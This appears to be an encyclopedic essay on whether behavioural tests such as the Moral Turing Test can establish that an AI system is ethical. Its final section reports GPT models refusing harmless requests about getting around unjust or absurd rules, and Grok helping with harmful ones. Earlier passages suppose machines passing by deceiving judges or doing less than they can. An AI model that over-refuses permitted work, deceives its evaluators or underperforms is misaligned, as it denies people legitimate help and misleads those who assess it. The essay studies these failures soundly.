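# Can operational tests show whether an AI system is ethical?

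## What it means to test an AI system for an ethical property

An operational test is a fixed procedure whose observable result people use to decide whether something has a property. Examples include measuring a table with a rod and giving an oral examination. Researchers and companies apply such tests to AI systems, mostly large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and often train further to follow instructions and use tools. Many of the tests concern skills such as arithmetic or programming. Others concern normative properties such as honesty, fairness and rightness, which have to do with how something ought to be or how well it meets a standard of value. People disagree about whether any procedure can establish that a machine has such a property, partly because they make different claims about what the same test shows.

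A man about to put his savings into a café shows his business plan to an AI assistant, which tells him the plan is poor. This reply could have several causes. The assistant may have something that works like a concern for the truth, so that it looks for faults and reports them because the man would otherwise believe something false. It may have learned a pattern from text in which reviewers respond to similar plans in similar words. Or its developers may have penalised flattery during training, so that discouragement became the safe reply to any hopeful request. The words are the same in each case, so someone who records only the words cannot tell which cause produced them.

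### Length and the measuring rod

The idea that a procedure can fix the meaning of a concept comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the American physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) took length as his example. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a rod along it from one end, marks where the rod stops, moves the rod forward to the mark, and repeats. The number of times the rod fits is the length. Bridgman thought the concept of length was nothing more than this procedure: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." A definition that gives the meaning of a term by stating what one does to apply it is called an operational definition.

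Einstein's work on simultaneity gave Bridgman one motive. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without stating how anyone would find out. Once Einstein specified a procedure, the answer turned out to depend on the observer's motion. Bridgman also had a reason from his own laboratory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new ways to measure pressure.

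An uncomfortable consequence of Bridgman's view is that different ways of measuring length define different concepts. Astronomers can't lay a rod from here to a star, so they use angles between beams of light, together with assumptions about how light travels. For Bridgman, the length they measure strictly deserved a different name. Physicists use the word "length" for both because the two procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both work. By the same rule, if one team measures honesty with a true-or-false quiz and another looks at what an assistant tells the owners of bad business plans, the two teams have two concepts of honesty until they show that their results agree. This caution is useful even to people who reject the rest of Bridgman's theory.

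Most philosophers rejected Bridgman's formula. Carl Hempel objected that it would create endless concepts, one for every way of measuring something. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Behaviourist psychologists had adopted his ideas more enthusiastically than anyone, yet B. F. Skinner, the most famous of them, wrote in chapter 28 of *Cumulative Record* that the formula "cannot be taken literally".

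A more modest form of operationalism survived in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding. He needed a measure he could control in an experiment, and he never denied that hunger is a feeling. A rat that has gone a day without food is probably hungry, though a sick one may not be. Later psychologists also treated operational definitions as provisional tools that leave the full meaning of a term open.

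### Turing's substitution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing applied an approach like Bridgman's to a mental property. He called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions by teleprinter. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator must say which is which. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. In the best-known version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

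Turing did not offer his imitation game as a definition of thinking. He allowed that a machine might think in its own way and still imitate a human badly, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) concludes in *The Turing Test* that Turing considered doing well in the game sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

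The gap matters for ethics because the machine's task in the game is to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that a machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would lose as soon as someone asked it whether it was a machine. Turing touched on ethics only in passing. He listed being kind and telling right from wrong among the things people say no machine will ever do, and remarked that they usually offer no support for these claims.

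Commentators disagree about what entitled Turing to replace one question with the other. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, so a machine thinks if it answers sensibly whatever one says to it. The philosopher Ned Block stated this reading and attacked it by imagining a creature that takes every response from a vast look-up table, with an answer stored for each possible input at each stage of its life. It would converse as well as anyone, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Such a table could hardly exist, since by one calculation fifty conversational exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries. The objection therefore shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee thought, but it tells us rather little about machines that anyone could build. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical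 implications*, objects instead that the game measures the interrogator's reaction, and that a gullible interrogator may mistake a weak performance for a good one.

James Moor proposed an inductive reading of the Turing test, in which a pass is good evidence of inner processes that amount to thinking. Moor argued that we believe other people think because that belief is part of a theory that explains what they do, and that we could come to believe a computer thinks in the same way. New facts could overturn that belief. For example, Moor would want to reassess the verdict if a hidden person turned out to have run the machine by remote control. It is doubtful that Turing meant the test this way. In a 1952 radio discussion, his colleague Max Newman took the test to forbid examining how the machine worked, and Turing did not correct him. Moor's reading could still be right about what the test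 is good for, even if Turing did not intend it.

Proudfoot defends a response-dependent reading, on which a machine thinks if we respond to it as thinking. She starts from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. The usual comparison is with colour, since on one account a tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Her criterion for thinking has the same form. According to *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an actual game with no limit on the topics.

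Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence in this way, but disputes the kind of response-dependence that Proudfoot attributes to him. Wheeler also cites Crispin Wright's warning that defining the observers as "whoever judges correctly" makes the criterion true by stipulation and useless.

This reading bears on ethics more directly than the other two, because several philosophers hold that "good" is itself a response-dependent concept. If they are right, the judges' reactions in an ethics test, under suitable conditions, help determine what good conduct is as well as detect it. The test's designers must then specify which judges and conditions are suitable, and "people with sound moral views" is the kind of answer Wright warns against. Turing also noticed that one man may find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does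 not. Similarly, the café owner may admire the assistant's candor until he hears about the penalty for flattery.

### What a pass can establish

People who argue about a test may be claiming that its result defines the property, is sufficient for it, or is evidence of it. These claims differ a good deal in strength. Suppose a tester sends the café owner's assistant a hundred business plans that experienced lenders have judged unsound, each with a hopeful covering note. To pass, the assistant must call at least ninety-five of them poor, and it does.

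If the test result defines honesty, then an assistant is honest if and only if it passes. Bridgman defined length in the same way, by the count of measuring rods. It does not matter whether the assistant passes because it cares about the truth, has learned a pattern, or was penalized for flattery. Engineers may still want to know why it passed, but that would not be a question about honesty. This definition limits honesty to what the procedure tests. An assistant that criticizes bad business plans, as the test requires, but lies about everything else counts as honest, and a test that uses medical questions defines a different property.

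A weaker claim is that passing the test is sufficient for honesty. On this view, a pass guarantees honesty, but a failure leaves the matter open, since the assistant might have failed because it knows too little about business. A single assistant that passes without being honest would refute the claim, and the assistant with the penalty for flattery looks like one. Block's creature serves as the same kind of counterexample in the argument about thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two possible replies to it: deny that the creature is possible, or accept that it is possible and insist that it thinks. One can also reply to Block that nobody could ever build the table, but an assistant that discourages everybody could be built, and it would score a hundred out of a hundred. Anyone who claims sufficiency must either devise a harder test or call that assistant honest.

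On the evidential claim, a pass raises confidence that the assistant is honest, but how much depends on what else could explain the pass. A result supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The hundred verdicts are strong evidence against the assistant being a flatterer, since a flatterer would have failed. They are not evidence of whether the assistant is concerned for the truth or was merely penalised for flattery, because we would expect the same verdicts in either case.

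A different trial, in which the tester submits a sound plan, could separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant with a concern for the truth would approve the plan nine times in ten, and an assistant with the penalty only once in ten. One approval would then multiply the odds in favour of concern for the truth over the penalty by nine. It may not rule out the learned pattern, since reviewers in the training text presumably praised good plans.

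Evidence of this kind gets stronger with longer questioning, more expert questioners and more sessions, and it can become very strong without becoming a guarantee. This partly eases a tension that Shieber (2008) describes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Philosophers mostly agree that passing Turing's test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet denying intelligence to a machine that really passed the full test would seem mere stubbornness.

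### Outputs, competence and agency

Testers also differ about what they are testing for. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable outputs, whatever produces them. All three versions of the assistant perform equally well on the hundred bad plans. Moral competence is producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Haas and others, in a roadmap in *Nature*, want tests to assess moral competence. An assistant has a claim to it if it calls a plan poor because the rent would use up the takings, but not if it would call any plan poor.

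The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson used a similar "because" when he refused to grant that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. (Moral competence, as defined here, does not by itself require feelings.) Turing answered with the viva voce, an oral examination that teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that a spring day wouldn't scan. The café owner could similarly ask which assumption makes the plan fail, then halve the rent and ask again.

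This kind of testing will probably expose an assistant that discourages everyone. The learned pattern is harder to classify. If it responds correctly to the rent and the takings however they vary, one could reasonably say that it has become a sensitivity to the right considerations, and that no further "concern" is missing. Others will require more, and the example does not settle which view is right.

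Moral agency is a separate property. A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can be held responsible for it. If the assistant is mistaken and the man gives up a sound business, someone may want to know whether the assistant is to blame or only the company that built it. A moral agent can still behave badly, as a human consultant does by flattering clients for the fees. Proudfoot counts moral agency among the attributes for which people have proposed tests modelled on Turing's. A machine passes the closely related Moral Turing Test if judges cannot tell its moral conversation from a human being's.

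How strongly a score supports a claim depends on which property the claim is about. A bank that only wants its assistant to tell customers when their plans are bad could reasonably treat the hundred-plan test as almost a definition of what it wants. The same result is some evidence of moral competence, but hardly any evidence that the assistant can bear blame.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score that the test produces. In the example, the construct is honesty and the score is ninety-five or more out of a hundred. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued, against the extreme form of operationalism, that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid.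 The question of validity therefore never arises for someone who says that the test defines honesty. For everyone else, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking how well the method coheres with the rest of what the concept means.

Physics has an encouraging precedent for measuring something that no one can inspect directly. In an example that Bridgman discusses, physicists could not lay a rod between two planes of atoms in a crystal. They calculated the spacing, about 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> cm, by putting X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light. They used the spacing and the crystal's density to work out the weight of single atoms, then used those weights to calculate the densities of other crystals that contain the same atoms. The calculated densities agreed with experiment, which gave physicists reason to trust the spacing.

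A tester can check the hundred-plan score in similar ways. Assistants with high scores should also admit their own mistakes, decline to invent sources and approve of sound plans. If they condemn sound plans too, the test has measured harshness.

The analogy fails in one respect. Physicists could use their theory to predict what else should be true if the spacing was right, but predicting what else an honest assistant would do requires an account of honesty, which is partly ethical. The account must specify whether honesty requires the assistant to mention a fault the man never asked about, and whether it allows the assistant to soften bad news for someone who is already frightened. Two testers who answer these questions differently can agree on how to score every transcript and still disagree about whether the test measures honesty. Testing the assistant on another hundred plans will not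 resolve that disagreement.

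## The view that passing a behavioural test is enough

Some philosophers hold that a machine acts morally if it behaves well when tested with searching enough questions. On their view, no later discovery about its inner workings could change that verdict. This is the sufficiency claim from the café example, applied to morality as a whole.

### The Moral Turing Test

The test at the centre of this debate comes from *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in 2000. Allen, who had worked mostly on animal cognition, told an interviewer in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that he took up the subject because a leading AI researcher had listed machine ethics among the problems philosophers could help with.

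Anyone who builds a machine to make moral decisions needs a way to tell whether it works, but a Kantian and a utilitarian would judge some of its decisions differently. Turing avoided a dispute about the nature of thinking by proposing a game instead, and Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested doing the same for morality. In their Moral Turing Test, an interrogator questions a human and a machine only about moral matters. If interrogators can't identify the machine more often than chance (half the time, with two candidates), the machine is a moral agent by this criterion.

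The machine only has to give answers that a person might give, whether or not they are right. If the interrogator asks whether a nurse may lie to a dying man about his daughter's accident, the machine can answer either way. The test therefore avoids the dispute about standards. But a machine can pass while sharing common human prejudices, and it could fail by giving a sound answer that few people would give.

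One of Allen, Varner and Zinser's own doubts was that a machine could pass by stating moral reasons well, even if it did not act well. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, point out that someone can correctly judge that Mr X did a good thing in helping Mr Y, yet never help anybody himself. To take conduct into account, Allen, Varner and Zinser described a second version of the test, in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of things a human being and a machine actually did, without any clues to their identity, and tries to say which agent is the machine. Thomas and Hussain object that the interrogator still has only descriptions to go on. That seems too strict, since juries also decide from descriptions of what somebody did. It matters more who chose the incidents and who wrote them up.

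The other doubt was about indistinguishability itself. An interrogator might recognise a machine because it consistently acts better than people do, and it would be odd to fail it for that. So they proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the interrogator says whether one of the two agents acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, want a higher standard. They argue that because people will depend on these machines, being as fallible as a human is not good enough, and robots should do better than people across different domains.

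A machine can clearly win the comparative test and still commit serious wrongs. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges read 100 pairs of descriptions and say in each case who acted less morally. They name the machine 40 times and the person 60 times, so the machine passes. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because judges who tossed a coin each time would name the machine 40 times or fewer in only about 3 per cent of such trials. In 35 of the 40 cases the machine's fault was minor, such as a curt reply to a grieving customer. In the other five it did something gravely wrong, such as telling a patient to stop taking a drug she needed. Most of us would rather deal with the person, whose 60 faults were all minor.

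The test counts every comparison equally. A tester could instead give grave wrongs more weight. If a minor fault loses one point and a grave one loses twenty, the machine loses 135 points and the person 60, so the machine fails. It does worse than the person whenever a grave fault counts for more than five minor ones. But whoever chooses the weight has to decide how many curt replies are as bad as one ruined life, and some people will answer that no number is, which is the kind of dispute the test was meant to avoid.

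### Morality without a mind

A tester could also refuse to weigh one wrong against another. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) describe morality as a threshold on what an observer can record about an agent, who is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is set at grave harm, the machine with five grave wrongs is evil, although it comfortably passed the comparative test. Two tests based only on conduct can therefore have opposite results for the same hundred incidents, so anyone who holds that passing a behavioural test is enough has to say which test they mean.

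Showing by testing that an agent meets Floridi and Sanders's standard is also harder than it looks, because the standard covers all of the agent's actions and a tester sees only some. A single violation is enough to show that the agent fails. But if it goes through 100 randomly chosen situations without a violation, its true rate of violations could still be nearly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

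Their larger aim was to show that something can be a moral agent without a mind, which they call "mind-less morality". They count anything that can do good or evil as a moral agent, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent of any kind, they say, a thing must respond to its surroundings (interactivity), change its state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

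Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. The café owner sees the assistant answer messages, work through a long spreadsheet unprompted, and become blunter when he asks it to, so at his level of abstraction it plausibly meets all three conditions. An engineer may describe the same system as a fixed set of numbers that go through the same arithmetic for every input. Under that description the rules never change, so the system isn't adaptable.

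This lets people say things they already want to say, such as that a company can do wrong by poisoning a river even if it has no mind apart from the minds of its staff. Floridi and Sanders count organisations and animals as possible moral agents. They also separate morality from responsibility, so the assistant could do wrong while only its makers are responsible for it. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the class of moral agents becomes much larger.

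Critics of this view can also use levels of abstraction to argue against it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses them to bring out the differences between computers and human moral agents, and asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. If observers are free to choose the level, a claim of moral agency at one level doesn't refute someone who has reasons to look at another.

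### Why conduct might be enough

The best general argument that passing a behavioural test is enough is that we judge people by their behaviour too. We call a neighbour honest because of what she does over years and in many situations, without inspecting her brain, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm make this case as a matter of engineering. They accept that consciousness, motives and intentions may all count, but argue that "performance is all we have access to" in judging both humans and robots.

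The argument is weak even in its own example, that we call a woman generous because she acts out of generosity. "Out of generosity" already names a motive, and her behaviour shows that motive only if we can rule out others, such as wanting to be admired. We can do this partly because we have long experience of people. We have much less experience of whether an AI system that behaves well in one setting will also behave well in another, or when no one is testing it.

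Allen defends a focus on function for practical reasons. In his interview he observes that machines already approve credit card payments and allocate hospital resources, and that armies are paying for research into robots that follow the laws of war. He argues that we need such machines to take account of the harm they may do, whether or not they are conscious. He and Wendell Wallach distinguish operational morality, where the designers decide in advance what the machine should do, from functional morality, where the machine has some capacity of its own to detect and weigh what matters ethically. They chose the word "functional" partly to acknowledge that such capacities may fall short of full human moral agency. So the argument supports testing for conduct, but Allen, one of the test's inventors, does not take it to show that a machine with functional morality is a full moral agent.

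In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the test as "a good sufficiency test for an artificial intelligence acting morally". His claim is only about acting morally, which requires less than having a good character or deserving blame. A sufficiency test may wrongly fail some machines, so a machine that fails because it behaves too well to be mistaken for a human doesn't count against his claim. To refute it, a critic would need a machine that passes the test but doesn't act morally.

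Such a machine might resemble a confidence trickster who visits an elderly widow for six months, doing her shopping and listening to her stories, because he wants to be in her will. Anyone who tested him during those months would pass him. Someone who thinks passing the test is enough can reply that this test was too short and should have run until the lawyer came, or that the trickster did act morally for six months and then stopped. The second reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who think that motives do not affect whether an act is moral.

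Proudfoot replied to Bohn in the same year with *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025) answered briefly in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. How much Turing's test supports the moral test depends on how one reads Turing. Applied to morality, Proudfoot's response-dependent reading implies that the trickster acts morally for as long as he fools suitable judges. Moor's inductive reading avoids that result, but only by giving up the claim that passing the test is enough.

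Calling machines moral because they pass a behavioural test might also narrow what "moral" means. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* cites what happened to the word "thinking" as a warning. We now talk easily of smart phones and smart cars without meaning that they are thoughtful or wise, and these older parts of the idea of thinking have dropped out of view. A defender of the test can reply that words do change and that the new use may be clearer. But the test would then answer a different question, and would not show whether a machine is moral in the older sense.

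### What happened when people compared GPT-4 with students

People argued about this test for more than twenty years before Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first systematic experiment. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports how GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, did on both versions. The technology has since moved on, but the results show how differently the two versions can turn out.

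The researchers used ten short scenarios, five describing moral transgressions, such as punching a pizza delivery boy, and five describing breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer to each. They gave GPT-4 the same request, with a limit on length, and kept its first answer every time, so only the human answers were selected for quality.

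A representative sample of 299 American adults completed the survey, and the researchers analysed responses from the 286 who passed the attention checks. Participants first read the passages in pairs, without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and said which was better on ten dimensions. When asked who had written the passages, only seven people guessed that a computer was involved. The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked them which one.

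GPT-4 passed the comparative test. Participants agreed with its answers more, and rated their author as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and as a better person. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. But GPT-4 failed the identification test. The typical participant picked out the computer's passage in seven of ten pairs, and four in five participants were right more than half the time. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

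These results are compatible, because a reader can prefer a passage and also recognise its source. In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man had robbed "a hard-working person", a detail the scenario doesn't contain. GPT-4 wrote about a violation of the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A reader can find GPT-4's answer better and also think that few undergraduates write like that.

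Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have revealed that a computer wrote them. Some of their own figures are slight evidence against this. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, yet they were a little better at identifying them on breaches of convention. If quality had been the main clue, one would expect the reverse, although ten scenarios are too few to settle the question. When explaining their guesses, about 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Participants gave these explanations after learning that a computer had written some of the answers, so they may have been guessing about their own reasons.

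The researchers also left GPT-4 at its default settings and did not ask it to write like a human. They acknowledge that it might have fooled more people with such an instruction. This is a serious problem for the original Moral Turing Test, because an instruction to imitate an undergraduate's prose could turn a failure into a pass without changing the moral content of the answers.

The comparative pass is also less impressive than it sounds. Scores on each dimension ran from −10, if the participant preferred the computer in all ten pairs, to +10, if they preferred the human in all ten. The median was −3 for intelligence but −1 for virtue, so the typical participant rated the computer more virtuous in only one more pair than they did the human. Ratings on the ten dimensions also tended to rise and fall together, as they would if a general impression of good writing influenced all of them.

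In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a professional ethicist, which is a much harder comparison than a first-year student. American raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But both experiments measure how moral expertise looks to members of the public, who may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the most important consideration. Aharoni and colleagues have a similar worry about their own result, that people will accept bad moral advice from a system that writes persuasively without regard for the truth.

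In both experiments, the model only had to write. If passing a comparative test is always enough, then GPT-4 acted morally by writing ten short paragraphs explaining what was or wasn't wrong with acts such as robbery. A sensible defender of this view will say that the test was too easy, and ask for long, open questioning and records of conduct.

### Checking the design instead

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to judging machines by imitation at all, including in the version of the test that uses descriptions of actions, so they think making the test harder won't help. A machine can pass for human by deceiving its judges, or by reasoning poorly but happening to give acceptable answers. It can also pass while doing less than it is capable of. For example, a hospital system that could check every drug a patient takes for dangerous combinations would pass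 by checking only as many as a tired nurse does.

They propose verification instead. Engineers should design a system to base its decisions explicitly on norms. Its reasoning should be open to inspection and reliably indicate what the system will do. Evaluators can then examine the design as well as the results.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a system by Anderson and colleagues that illustrates what an inspector could examine. It uses seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping faith with people, doing good and not doing harm. For each duty that bears on an action, the system multiplies the intensity of the effect by its duration and its probability, then adds up the results. Suppose an assistant built this way, again with invented figures, is deciding what to tell the café owner. Telling him the truth scores 6 for keeping faith, minus some amount *h* for the hurt it causes.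 Flattering him scores −6 for breaking faith and −12 for the savings he will probably lose, a total of −18. The assistant tells the truth if 6 − *h* is greater than −18, that is, if *h* is below 24. An inspector can work this out without running any trials, and can ask whether 24 is a sensible figure. Allen sees the same advantage in explicit rules, which show what a machine's ethical commitments are and can be used to explain its decisions.

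The objection from deception is strongest against the original test. In the comparative version, a machine gains nothing by seeming human, since it only has to act no worse than a person. A tester can also probe for bad reasoning by changing the facts of a case, as the café owner could by halving the rent. Verification also faces the problem of standards, because proof that a machine follows its norms doesn't establish that the norms are good or that they cover the situations it will meet. Arthur Prior, a logician who tried to work out a logic of obligation, held that we could infer our duty automatically if we had complete knowledge of both the situation and the relevant moral rules, but nobody has that knowledge. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that designers must settle for a restricted domain, and that there will probably always be cases outside it in which the system fails. Engineers usually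 find such cases by trying the system out. If the café assistant has badly misjudged the chance that the business will fail, inspecting its formula will not reveal that either.

For a system with explicit norms, evaluators would want both verification and behavioural tests, but this kind of verification isn't available for most current AI systems. Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and none of those numbers is labelled as a duty or as the weight of keeping faith. A company can write its norms in a document and train the model on it, but the document then influences the outputs without determining them, so proving something about the document would not prove it about the model. An evaluator can ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning is also output and may not match the process that produced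 the answer.

Engineers can put explicit rules around a trained network, and some of these rules can be verified. A bank can make sure that its assistant never moves money until the customer has confirmed the payment, because an ordinary program can detect both events. It can't do the same with a rule against misleading customers, because it would first need a way to decide whether a reply is misleading. If it uses another trained network for this, it has to test that network's behaviour to find out how well it decides.

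## The view that tests give evidence of moral competence

A developer who cannot prove that a trained network follows its norms can still gather evidence about how it makes moral judgements. Many researchers who now test language models take this approach. Like Moor with the Turing test, they treat a good result as evidence whose strength depends on the design of the test. They mostly want evidence of moral competence, not just moral performance.

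They have a practical reason for asking for more than acceptable answers. A hospital that let a model help decide who receives a donated kidney would soon meet a patient unlike any in the test. If the model did well in the test because it weighed medical need and likely benefit, it will probably weigh them for this patient too, but the hospital has much less reason to expect that if the test cases merely resembled cases the model had read about. Haas and colleagues argue in their roadmap, published in *Nature* in February 2026, that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that talk of the "moral expertise" of AI models presumes a capacity we have no tests for.

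People sometimes use "competence" in a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if we reserve the word for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models aren't competent. The tests in this section are meant to detect competence only in the weaker sense.

### Why good answers are weak evidence

A language model asked whether one may push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram will probably give an excellent answer. But its training data contains many discussions of that case, including the standard objections and replies, so a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model reasoned about the case or reproduced a pattern from that data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Tests written for people are little help because, as May notes, they were designed to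 find human biases and errors.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem a little differently, as imitation of the surface of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. The two descriptions call for different tests. Detecting copying requires cases the model can't have met, while detecting a lack of stable commitments requires asking many related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

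The best known of the roadmap's unfamiliar cases concerns a man who donates sperm so that his son and the son's partner can have a child. The son will raise his own half-sibling. This resembles incest, but no relatives have sex and the child's biological parents are unrelated. The arrangement may still raise other concerns, such as pressure within the family or what the child will learn later. According to a news report, *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the researchers would take a refusal based solely on incest as a sign of pattern matching. That seems fair, although many people would recoil from the case too, and one such answer proves little. The case also became less useful as a test when it appeared in *Nature*, because future models' training data will include it.

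Tests like this are adversarial, meaning they are designed to make an imitator fail. A model could pass one by luck or by giving a vague answer, so the roadmap also recommends confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. The most important sign is that the model's judgement changes when the relevant facts change, but not when other facts do.

It is hard to say in general which facts are morally relevant, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong, but it does matter to a man who has promised to be home every Tuesday. A tester therefore can't use one list of relevant facts for every case. The roadmap proposes test questions with many replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not.

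The remaining obstacle is pluralism, since norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. One proposed test has a model reason by medical ethics in one case and by military rules of engagement in another. A model that can do both has shown some understanding. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents the same flexibility as a problem, because a model that can speak from several incompatible moral perspectives may have no standpoint of its own. A shift counts in a model's favor if it responds to a relevant change of setting, such as from a battlefield to a hospital ward, and against it if it responds to something irrelevant, such as a customer's apparent wealth.

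Models can also be too uniform. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models agreed with people on dilemmas where most people agreed, but failed to reproduce the spread of opinion where people were divided. They also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. May and his co-authors suggest that solving the problem of pluralism might take a global initiative to develop separate evaluations for different cultures, rather than a clever test.

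### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each judge 20 short cases and each get 18 right. In one case, a man opens his flatmate's letters, and the right verdict is that he acted wrongly. The tester then writes two variants of every case. The first makes a change that should alter the verdict; for example, the flatmate is abroad and has asked the man to open his letters. The second changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the envelopes. The table gives invented results for both models, and for two imaginary models that respond to changes mechanically.

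| Model | Base cases right | Verdict altered when it should be | Verdict altered when it should not be | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 80 points |
| B | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 5 points |
| Never alters its verdict | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points |
| Always alters its verdict | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |

All four models score 90 per cent on the base cases. Model A usually changes its verdict when there is a reason to, and rarely changes it otherwise. Model B changes its verdict about as often in response to a blue envelope as in response to the flatmate's permission. If the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "not wrong", B gives the right verdict in between 7 and 11 of the 20 cases where the verdict should have changed, about as many as it would get by chance. Its 18 correct answers to the base cases probably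 came from familiarity.

A tester needs to include both morally relevant and morally irrelevant changes, because a model that never changes its verdict would look best if all the changes were irrelevant, and one that always changes its verdict would look best if they were all relevant.

The example also shows how the evidence accumulates. A model might get a good base score because it is competent or because it only recognises familiar cases. Both explanations predict the score, so it doesn't favour either. Suppose a competent model would alter its verdict after 90 per cent of relevant changes and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones, while a model that only recognises familiar cases would alter it after 45 per cent of either kind. Then each time the model alters its verdict after a relevant change, the odds in favour of competence double (90 divided by 45), and each time it keeps its verdict after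 an irrelevant one, they rise by a factor of about 1.6 (90 divided by 55). A case in which it does both multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and three such cases multiply them by about 35 if the cases are independent.

Those odds compare competence with only one rival explanation. Model A might instead have learned that words such as "asked" and "agreed" usually go with a milder verdict. It would then still do well on these variants, so the result can't count against this explanation. To test it, the tester would have to write a case in which the flatmate agreed because the man had threatened him. Testers will learn more by continuing to devise and test such explanations than by adding another thousand cases of the original kind.

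Something like model B's failure occurs in practice. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes a study in which his lab asked models for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In control cases, the model had good grounds to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, so a test that used only the control cases would have made their judgement look good. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about as undiscriminating but tended to help, even with many of the harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were somewhat better at distinguishing rules that deserved obedience from rules that did not.

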